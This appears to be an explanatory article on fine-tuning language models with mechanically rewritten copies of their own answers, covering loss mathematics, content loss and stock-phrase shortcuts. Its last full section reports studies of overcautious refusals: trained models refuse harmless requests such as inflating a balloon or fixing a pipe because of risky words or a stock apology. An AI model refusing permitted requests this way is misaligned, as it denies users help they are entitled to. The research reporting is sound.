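# Risks of training language models on mechanically rewritten versions of their own outputs

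## How models are trained on rewritten copies of their own answers

Developers often change a language model's behaviour by training it on edited versions of its own output. They collect its answers to a set of prompts, put each answer through a fixed procedure, and continue training the model on the results. The procedure can range from a line of code that adds a phrase to the end of every answer to an instruction to a model to rewrite the whole answer in line with a written principle. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude critiques and revises its own responses during training, using a document of principles that the company calls a constitution. The practice is inexpensive and clearly works in some cases. The worry is that the model learns from the edited text alone, without the reasons for the edits, and a fixed procedure tends to leave recurring patterns in that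 text.

### Tokens, targets and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and any text that already follows it, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The open model family Qwen3 has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, according to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of methods that train a model on its own generations. To produce an answer, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the answer ends. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can yield different answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

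Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further on pairs of a prompt and a target, which is the text the model should reproduce for that prompt. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the target more probable, which lowers the loss, defined as the negative logarithm of the target's probability. A target token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one at 0.2 adds about 1.6. Truth, usefulness and the developer's intention affect the loss only through the choice of targets.

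Researchers classify the text a model is trained to produce by its relation to that model. On-policy text comes from the model in its current state, while off-policy text comes from another source, such as a person, a different model or an earlier version of the same one. In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, a "policy" is whatever chooses the next action, which here is the next token. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares off-policy learning to watching a chess grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions a novice will rarely reach, and on-policy learning to playing one's own games. A model trained only on off-policy text can make an early mistake that the text never contained, then drift further and further from anything in its training.

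A rewritten answer is neither fully on-policy nor fully off-policy. It starts as on-policy text, and each edit makes it less so. Adding four words leaves the rest of the answer as the model wrote it, whereas a full rewrite by a different model may leave little of the original. Even unedited samples become less on-policy during training, because the model changes while the stored targets stay fixed.

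### The four steps

The pipeline samples answers from the model, rewrites them, filters the rewrites, and trains the model on those that remain. For example, suppose the prompt is "My train leaves at 14:40 and the trip takes 95 minutes. When do I arrive?"

Sampling means running the model on the prompt and storing its output, which is shown in the first row of the table below. The developer then applies a rewrite rule, a fixed procedure that turns an output into a target. The remaining rows show the results of five such rules.

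| Rule | Resulting text |
|---|---|
| None (the model's own output) | Ninety-five minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, so you arrive at 16:15. I am assuming that you do not cross a time zone. |
| Add a stock phrase | Ninety-five minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, so you arrive at 16:15. I am assuming that you do not cross a time zone. It is very likely. |
| Delete any sentence that states an assumption | Ninety-five minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, so you arrive at 16:15. |
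| Paraphrase | You will get in at 16:15, provided you stay in one time zone, because the trip lasts an hour and 35 minutes. |
| Join a wrong attempt to a right one | You arrive at 15:35. Wait, that is only 55 minutes after you leave. Ninety-five minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, so you arrive at 16:15. |
| Revise against the principle "mention what the user should check" | You should arrive at 16:15 if the train is on time and you stay in one time zone. Check the live timetable before you plan a connection. |

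The stock phrase is the simplest kind of template. A template is fixed wording that a rule inserts into many targets, sometimes with slots to fill. The wrong attempt might come from another sample of the same model, or from code that corrupts a correct answer. Some developers do the rewrite during sampling, by getting the model to leave something out as it writes. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* describes one such experiment from 2026, in which models trained on 800 of their own reasoning traces, generated without the usual expressions of doubt.

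The next step is a filter, which discards or replaces targets that fail some test. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used a simple filter for arithmetic problems. A program extracted the final answer from each rewritten solution, compared it with the final answer in the original, and went back to the original if the two differed. A similar check on the train question would compare each target's arrival time with 16:15. All five targets in the table would pass, including the two that have lost the remark about time zones, because a filter catches only the errors it tests for.

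Developers then pair each surviving target with its prompt and train the model on these pairs with ordinary SFT. They normally leave out any extra material used to make the target. In *Teaching Claude Why*, for example, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) added instructions to the prompt when they sampled answers from Claude and removed those instructions before training. This is meant to teach the model to give the improved answer without the extra material.

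### Why developers do this

The most obvious reason to have a model rewrite answers, rather than a person, is price. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that one item of human preference data (a person's judgment of which of two answers is better) cost from $1 to more than $10 in 2026, while the same judgment from a leading model cost less than a cent. Rewriting an answer takes more text than judging one, but the price gap is large enough that a model is still cheaper. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the cost of creating fine-tuning data for the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model at $10,000 out of a total of $294,000. Those figures cover only rented computing time, not the people who worked on the data.

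A rule can also replace many human labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the paper in which Anthropic introduced critique and revision, used about ten written principles to train a model to avoid harmful answers, where the usual method took tens of thousands of human judgments. A developer who changes the rule can regenerate the whole dataset overnight, which is impossible with a dataset written by hand.

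The third reason is that training on text far from a model's own wording can damage abilities unrelated to the new task, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Yang and colleagues trained a small chat model, Llama-2-7b-chat, on a dataset about calling software functions. When they used the dataset's own reference answers as targets, the model's score on HumanEval, a test of code writing, fell from 13.4% to 9.8%. When they instead had the model restate each reference answer in its own words and trained it on the restatements, it scored 15.2%. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the two versions differ by nine. Training on restatements also reduced the loss of safety, but only partly. After training on school arithmetic, the share of safe responses under attack fell from 89% to 55% with the reference answers and to 66% with the restatements.

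It also matters how recently the model generated the text. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on the models' own correct answers, without rewriting, and describe this as the usual first step for developers who have no human labels. A model trained only on answers sampled before training began still forgot much more than one trained by reinforcement learning to a similar level. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed much of the difference. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same finding in a method that samples answers to old prompts from the latest version of the model, keeps those that score well, and mixes them into ordinary SFT.

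These results support starting from the model's own text more strongly than they support altering it afterwards. Yang and colleagues rewrote outside text to bring it closer to the model's wording, and Chen and colleagues rewrote nothing. A rule that edits the model's own answers moves them somewhat away from its wording, although their closeness to that wording is what made them attractive as targets.

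### What makes a rewrite mechanical

A rewrite is mechanical to the extent that it applies one preset procedure to every output, without anyone judging individual cases. The most mechanical kind is plain text substitution, in which a program appends the same sentence to every output or deletes whatever matches a pattern. In a less mechanical kind, the program picks among several phrases according to a measurement. For example, in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) chose between phrases such as "It is possible" and "It is very likely" according to how well a model's repeated answers agreed with one another.

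Further along the range, the rule is an instruction to a model. For most tasks, Yang and colleagues told the model to write its own response with "the reference answer as a guide". The instruction stays the same, but the output depends on each text, and a capable model can follow it with something close to judgment. Critique and revision also belongs here, because the requests for a critique and a revision have fixed wording even though every revision differs. Hand editing by people who consider each answer on its merits falls outside the range.

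Projects often combine several of these methods. DeepSeek had human annotators rewrite reasoning from an experimental model, R1-Zero, in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of the reasoning, following the annotators' examples, and people checked the results. Because the process mixed human and automated work, it is hard to credit its success to either.

### Three questions to ask of any study

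Since few experiments are pure cases, it helps to establish a few facts about each before drawing a lesson from it.

In the strict case, the text being rewritten comes from the model that later trains on it, or from that model's starting version. Yang and colleagues started from answers in existing datasets, so their targets had the model's wording and someone else's content. DeepSeek used text from R1-Zero to train DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero had been made. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combined several sources. They kept a model's correct solutions to mathematics problems unchanged, had it retry the problems it had failed with guidance, and used expert solutions only where that did not work. All three kinds of text could contribute to an improvement from such a dataset.

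The rewriting can be done by code, a second model, or the model being trained. Code adds only what its author put into the rule. A second model adds its own vocabulary, habits and knowledge, so a model trained on its rewrites partly learns to imitate it. If the second model is stronger, the trained model may improve for reasons unrelated to the rule. Having the model rewrite its own answers avoids this difficulty, but flaws it can't recognize remain in the training targets.

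The rewriter may have information that the model will lack in use, which researchers call privileged information. It may be a reference solution, an error message from a failed program, or a page of instructions that the developer later removes. Robert and Qader take a test for it from robotics. Under this test, the information is safe if the learner can reconstruct it from what is available at the time of use, and harmful if the learner would have to assume or memorise it. Their example of the safe case is a driving system with only a camera that learned to imitate another system with access to the exact layout of the road scene. The camera image contained enough information to recover the layout.

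The train question illustrates both outcomes of this test. A rewriter that sees the principle about checks adds advice to look at the live timetable, and a model can learn to give such advice without further information. Now suppose the rewriter had that day's timetable, saw that the train was running 20 minutes late, and changed the answer to 16:35. The target would be accurate, but nothing in the prompt leads to it, and a model trained on many such targets would learn to state times it cannot work out. Privileged information can affect tone as well as facts. A rewriter that already has the answer has no reason to express doubt, and *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that training a model on its own better-informed output can suppress its expressions of uncertainty.

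### The suspected harms

Researchers suspect that mechanical rewriting does harm in three ways: stylistic collapse, shortcuts and content loss. The pipeline alone doesn't show that any of them will happen, so each needs to be tested by experiment. Stylistic collapse is a marked fall in the variety of a model's wording, syntax or form, which researchers suspect happens because one rule has shaped every target. A shortcut is a surface regularity that predicts the targets but not the behaviour the trainer wanted: if most targets end in "It is very likely", the model can lower its loss by adding the phrase to nearly everything, whatever the actual odds. Content loss occurs when the original contained something that nobody could recover from the rewritten text, such as an assumption about time zones. Researchers fear that a model trained on many such targets will stop supplying that kind of information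 even when a user needs it.

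## What the training loss rewards when targets are rewritten

Part of the concern about mechanical rewriting follows from the mathematics of SFT, without any experiments. A model trained for long enough on rewritten answers approaches the distribution of those answers. The same mathematics shows when a rewriting rule should do little damage, and what a model can learn from a rewriter that has more information than the model has.

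### The best possible student

Suppose a model answers a factual question with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The developer wants the model to admit doubt, and writes a rule that substitutes "I am not sure" for any answer that appears in fewer than half of the model's samples. The rule keeps A and replaces B and C, so 60% of the targets for this question are A and 40% are "I am not sure".

Mathematicians call the new distribution, F, the pushforward of the starting model's distribution, p, under the rule, f. Eikema and colleagues use the term for their own method of adding expressions of doubt. The probability of a target under F is the sum of the probabilities under p of every answer that f turns into it, which for "I am not sure" is 0.3 plus 0.1. If the rule involves chance, as when a model writes a paraphrase, each answer contributes its probability times the chance that the rule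 turns it into that target. A filter removes some targets and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

SFT then trains a model, q, on samples from F. Its average loss splits into two parts:

−Σ F(t) ln q(t) = H(F) + KL(F‖q)

H(F) = −Σ F(t) ln F(t) is the entropy of the targets, which measures how unpredictable they are. KL(F‖q) = Σ F(t) ln [F(t)/q(t)] is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from F to q, which measures the extra loss from predicting with q when the targets come from F. Both sums run over all possible targets t. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q and F are identical. Training changes q but not H(F), so it can lower the average loss only by shrinking the KL divergence. Both *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derive this for fine-tuning data in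 general, and Eikema and colleagues apply it to rewritten samples. The best possible student therefore reproduces F. A real network may be unable to represent F exactly, in which case the best it can do is the distribution q, among those it can represent, that minimizes KL(F‖q).

In the example, the student with the lowest average loss answers A 60% of the time and "I am not sure" 40% of the time. Its average loss is 0.67 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 0.98 nats for a student that answers A 90% of the time. The developer probably did not intend the 60/40 split. The model's doubt about the question is the same in every conversation, but the student states A flatly in most of them and declines to answer in the others, more or less at random.

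The training loss doesn't favour one rule over another if both produce the same targets on the training prompts. For example, if every training question is about trains and has an answer that depends on a timetable, then "mention the timetable when the answer depends on one" and "always mention the timetable" give identical data. The model can therefore learn the shortcut of always mentioning the timetable.

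### Where the pull falls

The loss on a whole answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens. By a lemma in *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the KL divergence between two distributions over texts is likewise the sum of the divergences between their next-token distributions, averaged over prefixes drawn from the first. For SFT, the first distribution is F, so training corrects the model at prefixes of the rewritten text, which may include prefixes that its own answers would seldom have reached.

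A network gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and a standard function converts the logits into probabilities. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's logit as the model's probability for that token minus the target's probability. A single stored text gives probability 1 to the token that appears in it and 0 to all the others. Averaged over many samples that share a prefix, these targets become F's next-token distribution after that prefix. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so it raises the logits of tokens that are more common in the targets than in the model's predictions and lowers the logits of tokens that are less common.

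If the rule leaves the next-token distribution after some prefix unchanged, the two terms cancel and the expected gradient there is zero. If the developer edits nothing, this holds after every prefix. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) and *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) both prove that the expected gradient is zero when a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) similarly notes that when one copy of a model teaches another, the loss starts at zero if both have the same prompt and settings.

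Suppose a rule opens every answer with "As far as I know", and the model originally began its answer with "As" with probability 0.01. The loss on that token is −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats, and the gradient on its logit is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99, close to the largest possible magnitude. Every other token has a gradient equal to its own probability, so the logits of the most likely original openings fall fastest. A word that used to begin 40% of answers, for example, has a gradient of 0.40. Once training has raised the probability of "As" to 0.9, the loss is down to 0.1 nats and the gradient is −0.1. The remaining words of the phrase probably have a lower loss from the start, because "far" is already likely after "As".

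The rest of the answer may add more to the loss than the phrase does, yet have almost no systematic effect on the model. Sumit and colleagues measured an entropy of 0.293 nats per token in answers to trivia questions by Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. At that rate, a 30-token answer adds about 9 nats, roughly twice the 4.6 nats from the first word of the phrase. Those 9 nats come from the randomness of sampling and are part of H(F), which training cannot reduce. The 4.6 nats are part of the KL divergence, so nearly all the systematic training pressure comes from the phrase.

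The model also learns how often the rule applies. If the rule adds the phrase to a random half of the answers, "As" opens 50.5% of the targets, including the few answers that would have started that way anyway. Training stops pushing up the model's probability of opening with "As" once it reaches 50.5%. If something in the prompt predicts which answers get the phrase, the loss rewards using that clue, whether or not the developer intended it.

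The effect of an added phrase also depends on its position. A phrase at the start changes the prefix of every later token. The model may favor different answers after "As far as I know" than it does without the phrase, in which case training also teaches it to continue as though the phrase were absent. A phrase at the end leaves the original tokens with their original prefixes, so the expected gradient from those tokens is close to zero. Training then mainly changes what the model does at the point where it would have stopped but the target continues.

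These calculations assume that the network can adjust its predictions for each prefix independently, but all prefixes share the same weights. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates a formula by Ren and Sutherland for how training on one prompt changes the predictions for another. The change is approximately the product of the learning rate, the gradient on the trained prompt, and a term that measures how strongly the network's outputs on the two prompts depend on the same weights. A phrase learned on questions about trains can therefore appear in answers about planes. The loss contains no term for prompts outside the training data, so the loss alone does not determine whether this happens.

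Large corrections to unlikely tokens may also contribute to catastrophic forgetting. *MIXSD* (2026) tested this idea by teaching Qwen3 models invented facts. Ordinary SFT on fixed answers cut the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on five general tests from 56.5% to 14.3%. Other targets were built from the model's own tokens, drawn at random from a version of the model that was shown the fact and one that was not. With an even mix, the average after training was 40.3%, and the model recalled 97% of the facts. The idea does not explain everything, because the average fell to 8.6% when all the tokens came from the version that was shown the fact, even though the targets were still in the model's own wording. A 4-billion-parameter model trained the same way kept most of its ability.

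### Small samples, repeated passes and sampling settings

The zero-gradient result applies to the average over fresh, exact samples from the model. Training departs from those conditions in several ways, each of which can change the model even when the developer edits none of its outputs.

A finite dataset represents a distribution poorly. When each prompt has only one stored answer, that answer makes up 100% of the data for the prompt, and the loss keeps falling until the model has memorised it. The errors tend to cancel in a single pass over many prompts, but by the second pass the model already assigns extra probability to the stored answers, and training on them again raises it further.

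Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on its own unedited answers for two passes, and repeated the cycle five times. The entropy of its generated answers fell from 0.293 to 0.117 nats per token over four rounds. When the model saw each answer only once, it kept 94% of its entropy per round, compared with about 80% when it saw each answer twice. Less training explains only part of this difference, because a model that saw half of the answers twice, for the same number of training steps as the single-pass model, kept 88%.

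Most of the remaining entropy loss came from top-p sampling, a common setting that keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, here 0.95, and discards the rest. When the top token had a probability of at least 0.95, the program always chose it. This happened for 73% of tokens at the start and 90% by the end. With exact sampling and a single pass, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 nats in the first round and 0.296 in the last, as the theory predicts. That version ran only once, and the model's confidence on a separate multiple-choice test still drifted despite the flat entropy.

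Sampling temperature has a similar effect. Dividing the logits by a temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If each answer is a single token, T = 0.5 turns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A model that trains on those samples learns the sharper distribution. At T above 1, the targets are flatter than the model's own distribution, so training on them flattens it.

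For the loss, then, sampling settings are part of the rewrite rule. Zhang and colleagues deliberately altered temperature and truncation when they sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained the model on the results without checking whether the programs worked. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming test, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Changing the temperature of the original model gave scores of only 41.3% to 43.5%. The researchers' explanation is that at many points in a program only one token is right, and the unlikely alternatives are mostly errors. Training on truncated samples removes those alternatives but leaves several options where there is a real choice.

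In a stranger version of the experiment, the training outputs were sampled at a temperature of 2 with no truncation, and about 62% of them contained no extractable code. The model trained on them still reached 48.1%, as long as truncation was on during testing. A target distribution can evidently be useful even if many individual targets are worthless, although these results are for programming and may not carry over to tasks with less clear right answers.

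### What a rule can lose

Content loss has an equally general explanation. If a rule computes a target from an output and nothing else, the target cannot carry more information about anything than the output did. This is the data processing inequality, I(W; f(Y)) ≤ I(W; Y), where Y is the output, f is the rule, and W is any quantity. The mutual information I is the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A fixed substitution therefore cannot raise the entropy of a set of answers, and it lowers the entropy whenever it turns two different possible outputs into the same target.

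The table applies this to the question with three answers, with entropy in bits.

| How the developer makes the targets | A | B | C | "I am not sure" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact samples, no edit | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.295 |
| Add a hedge to every answer | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.295 |
| Replace B and C | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.971 |
| Sample at temperature 0.5, no edit | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.857 |

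A hedge is a phrase that expresses how sure the speaker is. With the phrases that Eikema and colleagues chose, and perfect estimates of the model's confidence, the targets would be "A. It is likely", "B. It is unlikely" and "C. It is impossible". The last is an odd thing to add to one's own answer, but removing the hedge recovers exactly what the model said. Their paper proves that any rule which changes only the hedging preserves the distribution of the underlying answers. This holds exactly when a program appends the hedge, but when a second model works it into the sentence, the result depends on that model leaving the answer unchanged. The measured shift in answers after training was small.

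Replacing B and C with "I am not sure" loses 0.324 bits, because the targets no longer show which of the two the original answer was. That distinction is worth 0.811 bits and arises 40% of the time. If each answer is a single token, B starts with a probability of 0.3 and has a target probability of 0, so the gradient of the loss with respect to its logit is +0.3 and training lowers the logit. If B is the correct answer, a model that used to be right 30% of the time ends up never right. The weights may still encode the fact, and a different prompt may bring it out, but training on these targets doesn't reward stating it.

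Entropy measures the amount of information, not its value. If B and C were two spellings of the same name, losing the distinction would do no harm. A rule that deleted only false answers would also lower entropy, and Zhang and colleagues' model became better at programming after training on truncated samples. Judging a rule therefore requires looking at which outputs it merges. The inequality does mean that no later processing of the targets alone can recover what the rule removed, so it makes sense to keep the original outputs.

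### Rules that draw on outside knowledge

The data processing inequality applies only when the rule works from the output alone, so it doesn't cover a rule that also uses an answer key. If the key gives B and the rewriter corrects every answer, all the targets become B. Since the model gave B a probability of only 0.3, each target supplies 1.74 bits that the model lacked. The model can memorise the answer to the training question, but on a new question it has no key and has to predict the answer from the prompt and its own knowledge.

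Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, make this precise for a teacher that sees a reference solution and a student that does not. The student minimises its loss by matching the average of the teacher's predictions over all possible solutions, weighted by how likely each is given what the student can see. The loss that remains equals the conditional mutual information between the next token and the hidden solution, which is how much the solution would help predict the token once the prompt and the text so far are known. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, and Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, prove equivalent results. All these papers concern self-distillation, in which a copy of the model with extra information scores text that the student wrote. SFT on rewritten answers minimises the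 same kind of divergence, so the averaging result also applies there, except that the prefixes come from the rewritten text.

Suppose the rewriter that had information about the late train is applied to a dataset in which half of the trains are late and nothing in the prompts shows which. The targets are "Your train will be late" and "Your train will be punctual". The best student gives each a probability of one half, which leaves a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on the last word. It can predict every other word perfectly, including the unhedged "will be". The student therefore learns the confident wording without learning which trains are late, so it states as fact a guess that is right only half the time.

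Feng and colleagues prove that, for answers of any length from two tokens up, a teacher can always be correct and still teach the student nothing. As an illustration, an answer might consist of ten coin flips and count as correct only if all ten match. A teacher that sees the student's last flip in advance can match the earlier flips to it and always be correct. But the last flip is heads half the time, so what the teacher teaches for each earlier flip averages out to fifty-fifty, which the student was already doing. The student's chance of success stays at 1 in 512.

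One objection is that in mathematics an answer key would tell an ideal student nothing new, because the student could work out the answer from the problem. *Self-Distilled RLVR* replies that most problems have several valid solutions and that a real student cannot reliably derive the particular one in the key. This seems right, but the size of the gap then depends on the student's ability, which the theorem does not measure.

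Hossain and colleagues tested how much seeing a reference solution helps Qwen3-1.7B continue its own solutions after they are cut off partway. When the original solution had failed, the model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the reference and 37% without it. When the original had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the reference's advantage on failed solutions was 17 points, compared with 40 for Qwen3-1.7B.

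The outside knowledge may not be the main difference between the informed and uninformed copies of a model. When Hossain and colleagues broke down that difference for the small model, the format that switches on its extended reasoning accounted for 55%, the presence of a reference section with its instructions for 15%, and the content of the reference for the remaining 30%. In the larger model, the content accounted for only 17%. A developer who adds a solution to the rewriter's prompt also changes the prompt's layout and instructions, and the loss rewards imitating the effects of those changes too.

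Training on individual examples can do further harm. Averaged over all the solutions that could have accompanied a prompt, the gradient points towards the sensible compromise. But in practice each prompt comes with one solution, so the model can lower its loss by memorising the pairings. *Self-Distilled RLVR* reports that a model trained in this way began to refer to a "reference solution" that nobody had given it. These mentions increased over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked in the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The theory does not show that every answer key will make a model worse, and other experiments with the same basic method went better. Feng and colleagues found that it raised Qwen3-1.7B's average on three competition-mathematics tests from 38.6% to 42.8% after 100 updates. Hossain and colleagues found a gain of about 3 points at that size but only 0.14 points at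 8 billion parameters.

A rule can also use information beyond the output without creating a gap. A written principle starts as outside information, but the student can learn it if it is the same for every prompt. In the theorem's terms, a constant has no uncertainty, so its mutual information with anything is zero. The confidence estimates of Eikema and colleagues are a less certain case. They come from ten samples of the model's own answers, so they describe the model rather than the world, but a model writing a single answer still has to predict how well its other answers would have agreed. Robert and Qader's test, whether the learner can reconstruct the information at the time of use, gives the same result in both cases. Mutual information also measures how badly a rule fails that test.

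### Predictions

The mathematics leads to several predictions that experiments on particular rewriting rules can test. These predictions apply most directly to prompts like those in the training data, since the loss does not measure the model's behavior on other prompts.

- A model should use a stock phrase about as often as the rule did. It should save the phrase for suitable occasions only if the rule did so and the model can tell those occasions apart.
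- Adding words to an answer should change its content less than deleting or merging parts of it. If a rule consistently removes doubts, steps or names, the trained model should leave them out too, including when they would have helped.
- A paraphrase should pass on any regularity that survives the rewording, whether or not a human reader would notice it.
- Targets that contain a wrong attempt followed by a correction should teach a model to write both. To avoid teaching the mistake, the developer would have to leave those tokens out of the loss.
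- Rewrites that rely on an answer key should transfer tone more readily than knowledge, and do the most harm on problems that the model cannot yet solve. Revisions against a fixed principle should transfer better.
- Variety should fall most when a rule turns many different answers into the same text, when the model sees each target repeatedly, and when the developer samples at low temperature. A rule with none of these features that still caused a sharp fall would need another explanation.

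## Stock phrases added by rule: refusals and statements of uncertainty

A model trained on answers with an added stock phrase may learn to use the phrase in response to a crude clue, such as the word "kill", when the developer wanted it to depend on something subtler, such as whether a request is dangerous. This can happen when the clue predicts the phrase almost as well on the training data. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues showed the same problem in natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Models could rely on shallow cues such as negation words without working out what the sentences meant. Geirhos and colleagues described the general pattern in 2020 under the name "shortcut learning".

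### Refusals with and without the apology

The most detailed evidence on stock phrases concerns refusals. Safety datasets usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests with an apology, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by reasons. Models trained this way also refuse some harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested whether the apology causes these unnecessary refusals. In one of its examples, a Llama model trained on the standard form of refusal would not explain how to blow up a balloon, on the grounds that doing so might cause harm.

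Kim and Kim took 256 examples from a public safety dataset in which 89% of the answers consist of a refusal followed by reasons. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to edit each answer into several versions, for instance by deleting or moving the apology. They then fine-tuned four base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. Each run combined one version of the safety answers with the same 1,024 ordinary instructions and answers. The study is an imperfect case of the practice at issue here, because the models were trained on dataset answers edited by a larger model, not on their own outputs. But all the versions had the same source and editor, so comparing them still isolates the effect of the phrase fairly well.

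The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with requests after training. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless questions with alarming words, so a high compliance rate is good. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, so a low rate is good.

| Content of the safety answers | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
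| Apology, then reasons | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Apology in the middle of the reasons | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Reasons, then apology | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Apology only | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Reasons only | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Reasons only, in general terms | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Reasons only, naming the requested action | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

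Deleting the apology raised compliance with the harmless XSTest questions from 0.39 to 0.71. The other three models improved by similar amounts, as did versions of Llama and Qwen with about 70 billion parameters. Reasons worked best when they named the action. For a request about making fake money, "Counterfeiting money is illegal" was a better target than "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal". The second could follow almost any harmful request, so it gives the model less help connecting the refusal to what the user asked for.

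Answer length does not explain the difference. When Kim and Kim cut the reasons to one sentence, about as long as the apology alone, Llama scored 0.74 on XSTest, compared with 0.48 for the apology.

The models were only slightly less safe without the apology. Llama complied with 6% of MaliciousInstruct requests without it and 2% with it, and for Mistral the rates were 6% and 0%. With GPT-5.1 as the judge instead of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Llama's rates were 2% and 0%. On four further tests, which include prompts written to get around a model's safety training, the average rate of harmful compliance was 0.20 without the apology and 0.21 with it. Reasons that named the action were somewhat riskier, at least for Mistral, which then complied with 8% of MaliciousInstruct requests.

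A weakness in the study's measure of false refusals is that the judge counts any answer containing an apology, disclaimer or ethical caution as a refusal, even if the model goes on to help. In one such answer, a model asked how to shoot a goal in football apologised for having no body and then offered tips. Human readers mostly agreed with the judge, but they read only answers from the Llama model trained on reasons alone. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from apologies rather than withheld help.

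More data did not help the models tell the two kinds of request apart. When Kim and Kim raised the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048, the XSTest score of the Llama model trained on the apology alone fell from 0.48 to 0.16. The score of the model trained on reasons alone barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.70.

### How the opening words take over

The same apology did much less harm at the end of the answer than at the beginning, as expected from the analysis of the loss. Once a model has written "I'm sorry, but I can't", a refusal is very likely to follow, so whether it refuses depends on the first word or two.

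Kim and Kim measured how settled that decision was by the entropy of Llama's first token. For harmful prompts, the entropy was 1.11 after training on reasons alone and 0.04 after training with the apology, which means the model trained with the apology almost always opened the same way. For the harmless XSTest questions, it was 0.84 and 0.25. The two models differed much less on ordinary questions, at 0.76 and 0.62. Kim and Kim also blanked out the words of each prompt one at a time to see which moved the entropy most. By their reading, the model trained with the apology depended mainly on an isolated risky word in 48 of 79 XSTest prompts, while the model trained on reasons alone did so in none.

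To test whether the apology does harm because it is a refusal, Kim and Kim replaced it with "Thank you for asking!" and left the reasons unchanged. Llama scored 0.44 on XSTest, only slightly above its 0.39 with the apology. The phrase also lowered the other three models' XSTest scores, although Qwen's OKTest score hardly changed. Asked for the best way to fix a cracked pipe, the model trained with the phrase thanked the user, warned that pipes can be dangerous, and recommended a plumber. The model trained on reasons alone explained how to use epoxy putty.

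A phrase unrelated to danger can have this effect because of where it appeared in training. Kim and Kim seem to have added "Thank you for asking!" only to the safety answers, which made up a fifth of the data. If so, the phrase always followed a worrying request and preceded a warning. A model could learn to open with thanks whenever it saw a risky word, and then to give a warning, because nothing else followed that opening in the training data. The result also answers part of the objection about strict judging, since thanking someone is not a disclaimer.

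In a further experiment, Kim and Kim changed the association directly. They chose five words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and trained a separate model for each. The apology appeared only in answers to requests that contained the chosen word, about 51 of the 256, and the other answers gave only reasons. They then tested each model on 50 harmless questions for every word. Compliance fell for the chosen word in all 20 combinations of model and word. For Llama, it fell from 0.88 to 0.72 for "shoot" and from 0.64 to 0.52 for "steal".

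The paper describes the effect on the other words as small, but there were exceptions. Llama's compliance with questions about money fell from 0.60 to 0.36 when "money" was the chosen word, and to 0.42 when any of the other four was. Most of the drop therefore did not depend on which word was chosen. The model partly learned the association that the rule had created and partly became more cautious in general.

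### Phrases that follow the model's confidence

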